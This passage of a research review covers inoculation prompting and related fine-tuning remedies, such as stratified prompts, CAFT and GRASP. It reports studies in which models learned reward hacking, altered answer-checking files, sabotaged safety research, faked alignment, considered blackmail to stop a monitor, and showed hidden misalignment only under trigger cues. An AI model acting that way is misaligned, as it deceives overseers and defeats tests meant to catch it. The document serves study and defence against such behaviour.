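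The last dataset consisted of 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of five inoculation prompts produced a less toxic model than training normally and asking for a respectful reply when using the model. The strongly worded "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than a request for a "harassing" one. Asking for a response that would trigger a moderation system didn't work, perhaps because the model associated that description only loosely with any particular kind of response.

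### Scoring prompts before training

If the proposed explanation is right, developers can predict which training prompts will work. Before fine-tuning, they give the model each candidate prompt, measure how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and choose the prompt that elicits it most often. Wichers and colleagues compared 21 prompts for the mathematics data. Testing each prompt with five training runs would take 105 runs, while scoring them in advance requires only replies from the model before fine-tuning.

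They then trained models with every prompt and calculated how closely the advance scores matched the final results. The paper reports the correlations but not the intervals, which come from a standard approximation.

| Data | Model | Prompts compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tests | Mixtral Instruct | 10 | 0.57 | −0.09 to 0.88 |
| Agreement in mathematics | Gemma 2B Instruct | 21 | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
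| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B | 9 | 0.69 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| "Ambiance" in reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9 | 0.90 | 0.59 to 0.98 |

All four correlations are positive, but with so few prompts the first could be due to chance. The comparisons also included neutral and irrelevant prompts, which elicit little of the behaviour and do little to prevent it. Such prompts raise the correlation without helping a developer choose between two serious candidates. The score seems most useful for eliminating bad candidates. In the mathematics data, no prompt worked unless it elicited more agreement than usual, but three that elicited a lot of agreement still performed poorly.

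In a fifth case the method failed. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 7B cheat on programming tests, so all of them scored about zero, yet some worked well in training. Wichers and colleagues suspect that this model was poor at following instructions before fine-tuning. With Mixtral, a prompt containing a worked example of cheating also elicited no cheating but was still a good inoculation prompt. If a prompt can work without first eliciting the behaviour, the proposed explanation can't be complete.

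Safety training can also make the score less useful. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment often failed to do so, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings and kept the one that elicited the most misalignment. It told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Models may agree to play a role even when they would refuse a direct request.

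Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" greatly reduced agreement with wrong answers in the mathematics data, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective. Tan and colleagues found that calling the model "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but calling it "evil" was significantly less effective. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), two prompts for data that led models to identify as Hitler also gave substantially different results. A developer should score several wordings, then train with more than one of the best.

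### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both original papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat also changes the responses the model trains on and may lead the model to discover cheating sooner.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of reward hacking in the company's production training. Models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be more aligned than they were. When a system prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them, but the wider misalignment did not develop. No other remedy in the study prevented it as reliably. The prompt was therefore meant to prevent the wider misalignment, whereas Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop the cheating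 itself.

Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to company reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). This does not show how much the method contributed to either model's behaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass only by exploiting them, and ran each condition five times. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Without inoculation, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, models cheated just as much but scored about the same as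 models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny also cite a replication in which the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

To test whether the message would work if the model learned it beforehand, they also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than the models without inoculation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The researchers suggest that the documents were not strong enough to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. A model's stated approval of a behaviour is therefore a poor substitute for an inoculating instruction in the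 training prompts.

Results for the cheating itself are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used number puzzles in which a model could alter the file that checked its answer. Two Qwen models cheated nearly every time when a sentence was added to the prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*'s coding tasks, inoculated models still cheated between 23.3% and 45.1% of the time, depending on the test prompt. Models without protection cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training. The inoculated rates varied by 10 to 17 points either way, so some of the differences between prompts may be noise.

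The way many training methods assign credit may partly explain this. Jose and Stastny's method generates several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response cheats successfully, all of them score the same and the weights hardly change. An instruction that elicits cheating every time from the start would therefore leave little to reinforce, whereas one that elicits it only some of the time would produce mixed groups, in which the cheating responses score higher and become more common.

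### Meaning and arbitrary markers

An instruction could also work without eliciting anything. Suppose the shop put the meaningless code "ZX41" on every rude log. The assistant might learn to be rude only when it sees the code, and removing the code would then make it polite. An instruction that worked this way would be an arbitrary marker, like the planted dates in the film reviews.

In the formula, an instruction that works through its meaning reduces the difference between what the model already does and what the examples show, while one that acts as a marker reduces k, the share of learning that carries over to prompts without it. When k is low, little of anything the examples teach carries over, so the shop's assistant would lose the refund decisions along with the rudeness. The shop can compare three versions of the training prompts: plain, with the instruction, and with a meaningless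 code of similar length. It should measure how much rudeness each version elicits before training, then test the trained assistants on prompts without the instruction or code. If the instruction reduces rudeness much more than the code does, and both preserve the refund decisions equally well, the instruction's meaning matters.

Tan and colleagues ran a more controlled version with Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then continued training it on capitalized Spanish under one name or the other. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" shifted the model away from capitals, but less strongly. After training under that name, the typical probability of an uncapitalized Spanish answer to a neutral prompt was still under 1% (a log probability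 of about −5). Neither name has anything to do with languages or capitals, so they should have had the same effect if they were only markers. Their effects differed because of what the model had learned to associate with them, which is good evidence that elicitation matters.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the meaning of the training prompts. Models can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. GPT-4.1, told to love owls, wrote about 30,000 lists of numbers, and a copy fine-tuned on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Training prompts about loving owls prevented the increase, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude toward owls, although the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

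Markers can work when the model can learn their meaning from the data. Africa and Holmes added a new token to three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In one version, they first taught the model that the token stood for the unwanted trait. In another, they skipped this step and gave it the same internal representation as the word "thing". Half of the fine-tuning examples were clean and lacked the token, so its presence predicted the trait perfectly. After training with the untaught token, typed text resembling the token could bring back reckless sports and financial advice, which suggests that the model had tied the trait to the marker. After training with an ordinary English instruction instead, that instruction or a translation of it could also bring back the trait.

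A developer can also test the trained model on translations of an instruction, which share its meaning but not its words, or on negations, which change the meaning but keep most of the words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to a special token earlier in training. Negating the prompt often still elicited misaligned answers, and so did replacing the token with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. Similarity between the model's internal states under the new prompt and the training prompt predicted this better than shared words or similar meaning did. That evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

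## Behaviour that appears only near the training wording

Inoculation prompting trains a model with one prompt and then uses it with another. If a bad behaviour is rare afterwards, the model may not have learned it, or it may have learned to show it only when the prompt resembles the one from training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that researchers sometimes credit a method with preventing a behaviour that the model has in fact learned.

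This effect has been called conditionalization. A model has conditionalized a behaviour to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it shows the behaviour substantially more strongly on prompts that contain the pattern than on a diverse set of prompts that don't. The pattern can be a fixed system prompt, a repeated phrase or even the markers of a chat template. Conditionalization means a low k in the formula for inoculation, because little of the learning carries over to other prompts.

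### How a change of prompt can look like a cure

Suppose the shop trains two assistants on the same rude logs. It pairs every log with prompt A, "You are a helpful assistant", for the first assistant, and with prompt B, a fact about the planet Venus, for the second. The table gives invented rates of rude replies.

| Training | Tested with A | Tested with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
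| Rude logs with prompt A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Rude logs with prompt B | 20% | 60% | 40% |

If the shop tests both assistants only with A, it sees rates of 60% and 20% and may conclude that a fact about Venus prevents two-thirds of the rudeness. Testing with B as well shows that the two assistants are equally rude on average and each is ruder under its own training prompt. A prompt that prevented the rudeness would give low rates in both columns.

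Inoculation prompts need a more careful test because even an untrained assistant is rude when the prompt says "You are rude to customers". A high rate of rudeness under that prompt therefore proves little about the effect of training. The shop should use several prompts that don't ask for rudeness, and run the untrained assistant on the same prompts for comparison.

### Irrelevant prompts and rephrasings

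Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation prompting. They trained models on the same data with a fixed inoculation prompt, with many rephrasings of it (usually thousands), or with a fixed irrelevant prompt. The irrelevant prompts included a fact about Venus and "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York". These prompts did not elicit the behaviours before training, so elicitation can't explain their effects. This is how the researchers graded their evidence for three effects:

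| Data | Irrelevant prompt suppressed some traits | Fixed inoculation prompt suppressed wanted and unwanted traits | Rephrasing restored some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
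| Reward hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit debates | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The clearest case came from the experiments on pairs of styles, where a model trained on French answers in capitals, with one fixed prompt asking for capitals, hardly learned to answer in French. When thousands of rephrasings replaced the fixed prompt, the model learned to answer in French but still not in capitals. In most other experiments, rephrasing the prompt also brought back the unwanted trait. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

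Rephrasing therefore can't cleanly separate the two explanations. It removes the fixed wording that a model could tie everything it learns to, but may also make it harder for the model to link the unwanted trait to the request for it. Riché and Warncke say they don't know how much each effect contributes.

Researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code or reward hacks using Qwen2.5's default system prompt, then tested them with "You are a helpful assistant". In both cases, emergent misalignment was substantially lower than when they used "You are a helpful assistant" for both training and testing. Neither prompt mentions code or bad behaviour, so an experimenter could easily overlook the difference between them.

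In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, by contrast, irrelevant training prompts made both traits more common on general chat prompts. On mathematics problems like those in the training data, the training prompts made no difference because both traits were already close to their maximum. A fixed training prompt does not always confine what a model learns to contexts that resemble it, and nobody has a rule that predicts when it will.

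A training prompt can also fail, independently of conditionalization, because it asks for exactly what the examples show, as an instruction to refund everyone who writes "please" does. Emergent misalignment then falls because the model has almost nothing to learn from the examples. Riché and Warncke suspect that this happened with several of their prompts, such as one that asked for harmful medical advice.

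These experiments have serious limits. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models were weaker than those in the original studies. In three experiments, the "wanted" trait was a fault, such as writing insecure code. The unwanted trait was the broader misalignment that followed from it, so anything that slowed learning would have reduced both. In the Reddit experiment, training made the model less persuasive, whereas Wichers and colleagues found the opposite.

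Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of the benefit in some experiments, but they can't say how much. They still think that inoculation acts mainly on the unwanted trait when it works well. The blog post *Selective inoculation* (2026) supports this with one training run per condition on Qwen2.5-7B. Training with an irrelevant prompt reduced evil answers under the model's default system prompt, but less so under another harmless one, while training with an inoculation prompt reduced them under both.

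### Misalignment that standard tests miss

*Conditional misalignment* tested three ways to reduce emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three worked on the usual open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then reworded the questions or added a system prompt so that the input resembled the training data.

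| Training data | Model | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
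| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A teaching purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the recipe data, a dish contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if it contained fish. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages that began "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and to none that mentioned a road trip instead. Its score on a standard truthfulness test did not change, so the test would not have revealed the problem either.

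The mixture of code and chat resembles the refund logs. The bad examples all looked like programming tasks and the good ones all looked like conversations, so a model could lower its loss by behaving badly only when the text resembled code. A system prompt that asked for the answer inside a Python string brought out the bad behaviour, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under this prompt.

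Diluting the insecure code with good data did little to weaken this link. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data and 22.3% when it made up 20%. On some questions the rate was highest at an intermediate share. Without the coding prompt, the average rate stayed at or below 0.4% at every share up to 90%, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have thought that a little good data had solved the problem.

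Later fine-tuning on good chat examples worked much better. The paper points out that misalignment was still ten times as common with the coding prompt as without it, but both rates were tiny. The rate with the prompt was 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). This is weak support for the claim that the problem persists after such training, although even rare failures can matter in a widely used model.

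The teaching result qualifies the earlier finding by Betley and others that a teaching context in the training data prevents broad misalignment. That finding still held for ordinary questions, but when the test prompts also mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless prompts with the same "You are a…" form brought the misalignment back, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The highest misalignment rate across all the prompts was 31%. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

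Wording had an even larger effect in an experiment that mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography into 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format, as did the tests. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave the name in at most 1% of replies when tested without a system prompt. Under the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation.

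Prompts with some of the same words also brought the name back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it appeared in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back, although it means the opposite. These models seem to have responded partly to the words and partly to the form of the instruction. A differently worded inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the name in every training run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

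Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. *Conditional misalignment* offers several explanations and tests two of them. The first is that a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own responses, and the second is that Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered.

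The researchers tested the effect of training on a model's own responses, using confident wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

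Including reasoning in the training examples also lowered the rate. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after ordinary training on another model's answers and 3.1% when the examples included that model's reasoning. But the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, so the reasoning text accounts for a small part of the drop. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning itself.

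### Varying the training prompt

Some researchers who work on inoculation reply that the training data should show the model what to do without the prompt. If every example carries the same instruction, the data don't show how the model should behave in other contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore add a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, and give them different prompts. They call this method stratified inoculation prompting.

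In their main experiments, 95% of the original examples showed both behaviours and kept the inoculation prompt. The other 5%, or 250 examples, were clean. The researchers repeated these until they filled a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. An earlier post by Dymkiewicz and colleagues gives examples from a model that had to learn French without capitals:

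| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Inoculation, for the flawed examples | "You write every response in ALL CAPS" |
| Neutral | "Please act as a supportive assistant" |
| Unrelated | A statement about where snow leopards live |
| Opposite in meaning | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" |
| Direct rejection | An order not to follow the inoculation prompt, which it then quotes |

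The researchers compared this method with ordinary inoculation on the same original examples, using six pairs of behaviours and five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and ran each condition three times. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Scores for the wanted behaviour come from tests with "You are a helpful assistant". Scores for the unwanted behaviour are averages over six families of prompts that don't ask for it, including some that resemble the inoculation prompt.

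| Wanted / unwanted behaviour | Wanted, ordinary → stratified | Unwanted, ordinary → stratified | Unwanted, trained only on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 93.6 → 95.4 | 50.7 → 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 → 71.2 | 31.1 → 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 67.9 → 81.0 | 21.0 → 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 → 83.0 | 62.5 → 31.6 | 30.1 |
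| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 → 80.1 | 79.1 → 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 → 90.2 | 72.9 → 29.7 | 19.7 |

On average, the unwanted score fell from 53 to 22, compared with 16 for models that saw only clean data. The wanted score rose in five of the six cases, though two of those gains could be due to chance. Technical terms became rarer, perhaps because the clean financial answers contained fewer of them. A model trained only on clean answers also used fewer technical terms than a model trained only on flawed answers.

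Broader misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% of coherent answers after training on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% after sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% after medical advice. The financial figures are the least certain because the researchers excluded more than half of the stratified models' answers, mostly for incoherence.

The improvement could come from the repeated clean examples or from the varied prompts. To separate the two, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used every example once and changed only the prompts on the clean 5%. Varied prompts usually lowered the unwanted score, but not in every experiment. For French and capitals, the score was 31.4 when every example carried the inoculation prompt, 28.9 when the clean ones carried one neutral prompt, and 9.8 when they carried varied prompts. In the poetry experiment, the score rose from 19.8 to 29.8 with one neutral prompt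 and to 24.4 with varied prompts.

A developer who has 250 clean examples could also discard the flawed ones and train only on the clean ones. When the researchers did this, repeating the clean examples until the training was equally long, the unwanted behaviour was rarer than with stratified inoculation. The models kept about 91% of the wanted behaviour that training on a full clean dataset produced, compared with 97% for the stratified method. Training on only the clean examples worked badly in the financial experiment, where 287 of 600 answers were too garbled to score. In the sports experiment, it scored 66.2 for the wanted behaviour, against 83.0 for the stratified method. In the other four experiments, the two methods' scores were within 3 points of each other.

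The method also depends on identifying the clean examples correctly. Treating flawed examples as clean made the unwanted behaviour much more common, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. The shop should therefore use varied prompts only for logs it is sure are polite.

Stratified inoculation narrows the set of prompts that bring out a behaviour but doesn't remove the behaviour from the model. In the French experiment, the exact inoculation prompt still produced answers with 90.6% capital letters, while other direct requests for capitals produced 14.0%. The model had associated capitals with the prompt's exact wording far more than with the request itself. To weaken this link, the researchers replaced up to half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

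*Inoculation Adapters* proposes a method that avoids training prompts of this kind. Developers first train a small set of extra weights on the unwanted behaviour alone. They freeze these weights and keep them attached while a second set learns from the flawed data, then discard the first set. Prompts that resembled or negated an inoculation prompt brought back less of the unwanted behaviour than they did after ordinary inoculation, but the simplest version of the method also kept less of the wanted behaviour. Maxime Riché co-wrote this paper, *Don't Inoculate Everything* and the study of irrelevant prompts, so the three do not independently confirm each other.

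### When good behaviour depends on the wording

Conditionalization applies to good behaviour as well as bad. Suppose the shop trains its assistant on thousands of courteous replies, all under the same system prompt. The assistant may become courteous mainly under that prompt. If the shop later rewrites the prompt, or a partner uses the model with one of its own, the assistant could become less courteous without any further training.

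The best direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Dymkiewicz and colleagues changed only the prompts on the clean 5% of the data. Every model was trained on the same answers, nearly all of which showed the wanted behaviour.

| Wanted behaviour | Inoculation prompt on all examples | One neutral prompt on the clean 5% | Varied prompts on the clean 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction | 90.5 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
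| French | 52.9 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Stating confidence | 70.9 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Historical context | 78.7 | 77.3 | 73.4 |
| Technical terms | 88.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Conditional guidance | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.0 |

In the first three rows, a different prompt on one example in 20 raised the wanted behaviour by 8 to 13 points, so part of what the model had learned depended on the training prompt. The neutral prompt was the same one the researchers used in the test, which could have exaggerated its benefit. But varied prompts worked about as well, so an exact match is probably not the main reason for the gain. In the last three rows, where the unwanted behaviour was harmful advice, the different prompt did not raise the wanted behaviour.

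*Selective inoculation* found a similar dependence in behaviour more serious than the use of French. Half of its training examples contained evil answers. In one version, those examples carried an irrelevant prompt, while the good examples kept the model's default prompt. The trained model gave few evil answers under the default prompt but more under a different harmless prompt. Its good behaviour was therefore partly tied to the wording that had accompanied the good examples, though this evidence comes from one training run on one data mixture.

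*Conditional misalignment* cites an Anthropic result that is the nearest evidence at production scale. After models had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks, the company gave them safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Agent tasks differ from chat in tools, length and goals as well as wording, so this result can't show that wording alone caused the difference.

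There is therefore little direct evidence that uniform wording makes honesty or harmlessness fragile. Some habits also spread well beyond the training prompt, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins appear to have done. The shop can check whether its assistant's courtesy depends on the training prompt by measuring it under that prompt, under no system prompt and under several new prompts that describe the same job, and comparing each result with the assistant's courtesy before fine-tuning.

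## Removing a cue or weakening its hold

If tests show that "please" sways the refund assistant, the shop can change the logs, the training loss, the model's internal representations or the instructions sent with each request. Other options are removing a reward that favours a word, as OpenAI did, and changing what the training prompts ask for, as in inoculation prompting. The choice depends largely on how much the shop knows about the cue.

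### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is a filter that deletes "please" from every log. But the assistant could then learn from "I'd be grateful" or another sign of courtesy that is more common in legitimate requests. The shop can go further by balancing the data, adding polite requests that break the policy and blunt requests that meet it until courtesy no longer predicts the decision.

Balanced data can work very well when the developer knows the cue. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. A classifier fine-tuned on these reviews scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same pattern, but 53.3%, about the same as guessing, on ordinary reviews that contained either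 word. Training on an equal number of randomly chosen reviews raised the score on those ordinary reviews to 95.6%.

But developers often don't know what the cue is. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that real datasets contain unknown biases that are hard to separate. Adversarial filtering tries to avoid this problem by training a model on the dataset and removing the examples the model solves easily. This would remove nearly all the refund logs, because "please" makes every log easy to solve.

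Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can ever remove every spurious correlation. They describe an arms race in which researchers filter a dataset more aggressively and larger models then solve it anyway. The first models tested on SWAG and HellaSWAG, two filtered tests of common sense, scored 59% and 47%. Within a year or two, other models reached 86% and 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky think the larger models found subtler correlations, but the scores could also have risen because the models had become better at the task.

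Schwartz and Stanovsky's logical argument is stronger. A dataset balanced for every combination of words would leave a model nothing to learn, because every complete text would have to appear equally often with every label. They leave open whether partial balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing would be undesirable. They cite an estimate that only about 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit, so readers fill in the rest with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model wouldn't learn that default from a dataset in which gifts please people exactly half the time. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers have good reason to remove.

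These are arguments against removing every correlation, which few developers need to do. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization. Eisenstein proposes concentrating on words that don't affect the right answer, so the shop could balance courteous wording and keep the link between receipts and refunds.

As alternatives, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest richer training contexts (such as negation and sarcasm), less fine-tuning, and models that can decline to answer. A sentiment classifier they tested labelled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, though it could express delight or disappointment. A refund assistant that could ask for a receipt would have less need to guess from a customer's tone.

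### Edited examples and varied phrasing

The shop could also have a language model write counterfactual examples by changing the polite wording in each log and keeping the decision. Some edits will go wrong. If the model deletes "I've attached the receipt" along with "please", the assistant will learn from that log to refund a customer without a receipt.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculated how many bad edits training can tolerate. The calculation assumes a simple linear classifier, edits to every training example, and features that are independent of one another once the label is known. The classifier gets the right answer even when every cue misleads it, provided that the share of bad edits stays below

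δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

Here p is how often the intended feature points to the right label, and R is the sum of the log-odds of the cues that the edits leave untouched. If the intended feature is right 95% of the time and a single untouched cue is right 90% of the time, σ(R) is 0.9 and the limit is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. The reviewer of *UNMASK*'s edits rejected 6 in 100, which would be slightly over that limit. If the edits covered every cue, the limit would rise to 50%.

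The tolerance can disappear when an untouched cue is always right, as in the refund logs. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the hardest group of cases to zero after 873 training steps. To fit that one example, the classifier had to stop using the intended feature. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance. In theory, one genuine example in which the untouched cue is wrong also restores some.

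When the cue is the form of a sentence, developers can vary the phrasing within each subject area, but they also need to use the same forms across areas. If geography questions use ten forms and film questions use ten others, a model can still infer the subject from the form. Varied phrasing can also strengthen unwanted behaviour, as it did when researchers rephrased inoculation prompts.

### Changing the training objective

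Other methods change how the model learns from the data, without changing the data itself. Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the filtered reviews led the model to represent "movie" as if it were a word of criticism. The words with the most similar internal representations to "movie" included "film" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "fooled" afterwards.

Their remedy, called "doN't Forget your Language", limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its original state. One version adds a penalty to the loss:

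loss = classification loss + c × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie" from 53.3% to 91.3%. A cruder version, which froze the language model and trained only the final classification layer, reached 77.3%.

The method assumes that the original model lacks the unwanted association. If pretraining has already linked "please" with favourable replies, staying close to the original preserves that link. The Amazon experiment was also easier than the shop's problem because its reviews without "book" or "movie" included both positive and negative ones, so the classifier had to learn sentiment to label them correctly, while the refund logs contain no such cases.

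Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, mix examples inside the model. A small classifier is likely to learn the easy cues first, so they treat the training examples it gets wrong as exceptions to those cues. During training, they blend the main model's representation of each typical example with that of a random exception that has the same label:

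z = (1 − λ) × typical example + λ × exception

The share λ varies randomly between 0 and 0.5, so the typical example always makes up at least half of the blend. Blending weakens the features that only the typical examples share. On MultiNLI, the method raised BERT's accuracy on an out-of-distribution test from 62.4% to 75.6%, averaged over five runs. It also helped seven other models, including one with 3 billion parameters.

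But this works only if the dataset contains exceptions. The refund logs have no blunt legitimate requests to blend with the polite ones, so the shop would have to write some first, which would already mean changing the data.

### Blocking a direction inside the model

Fine-tuning can also teach a trait that runs through all of the responses, such as the malice that accompanies insecure code. Casademunt and others introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent this. Developers first identify a direction v in the model's internal state that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each internal state h that lies along it:

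h′ = h − (h · v) v

Training can't then lower the loss by making use of that direction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* objects that someone has to recognize and label the concept, and that removing it may also remove information the task needs. Its alternative, GRASP, tries to find the unwanted direction without labels and then blocks only new learning along it. The procedure has three steps:

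1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, which learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix.
2. For each correction, use a standard decomposition to find its largest single component, uvᵀ. The vector v describes the input that this component responds to, and u describes what it adds to the output.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove this component from the gradient G, the matrix that tells training how to change the weights:

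G′ = G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the component the gradient contains. Anything the original model had already learned along that direction remains.

The largest component might reflect the task instead of the trait, so the method depends on three assumptions. The trait must push the weights in much the same direction in every example. The task must be varied enough that its effects spread over many directions. The link between trait and task must be improbable under the pretrained model, because improbable text produces larger gradients.

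Under these assumptions, the paper proves a lower limit on how closely the component matches the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring random noise, the limit is

1 − 2T / (S√r)

where T is the size of the task's average gradient, S is the size of the trait's, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If T is half of S and r is 25, the match is at least 0.8. If r is 1, the limit is zero and guarantees nothing.

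The last two assumptions are both doubtful for the shop. Choosing between refund and refusal is a much narrower task than writing code, and a pretrained model probably already associates courtesy with a favourable reply. The largest component might therefore be the refund decision itself. The experiments also tested traits in the model's responses, not a word in the user's request.

GRASP worked well for those traits. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.0% of the time, not counting incoherent answers. The rate was 0.5% and 2.4% with two versions of CAFT, and zero with GRASP. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from about 20 in 800 to 5.

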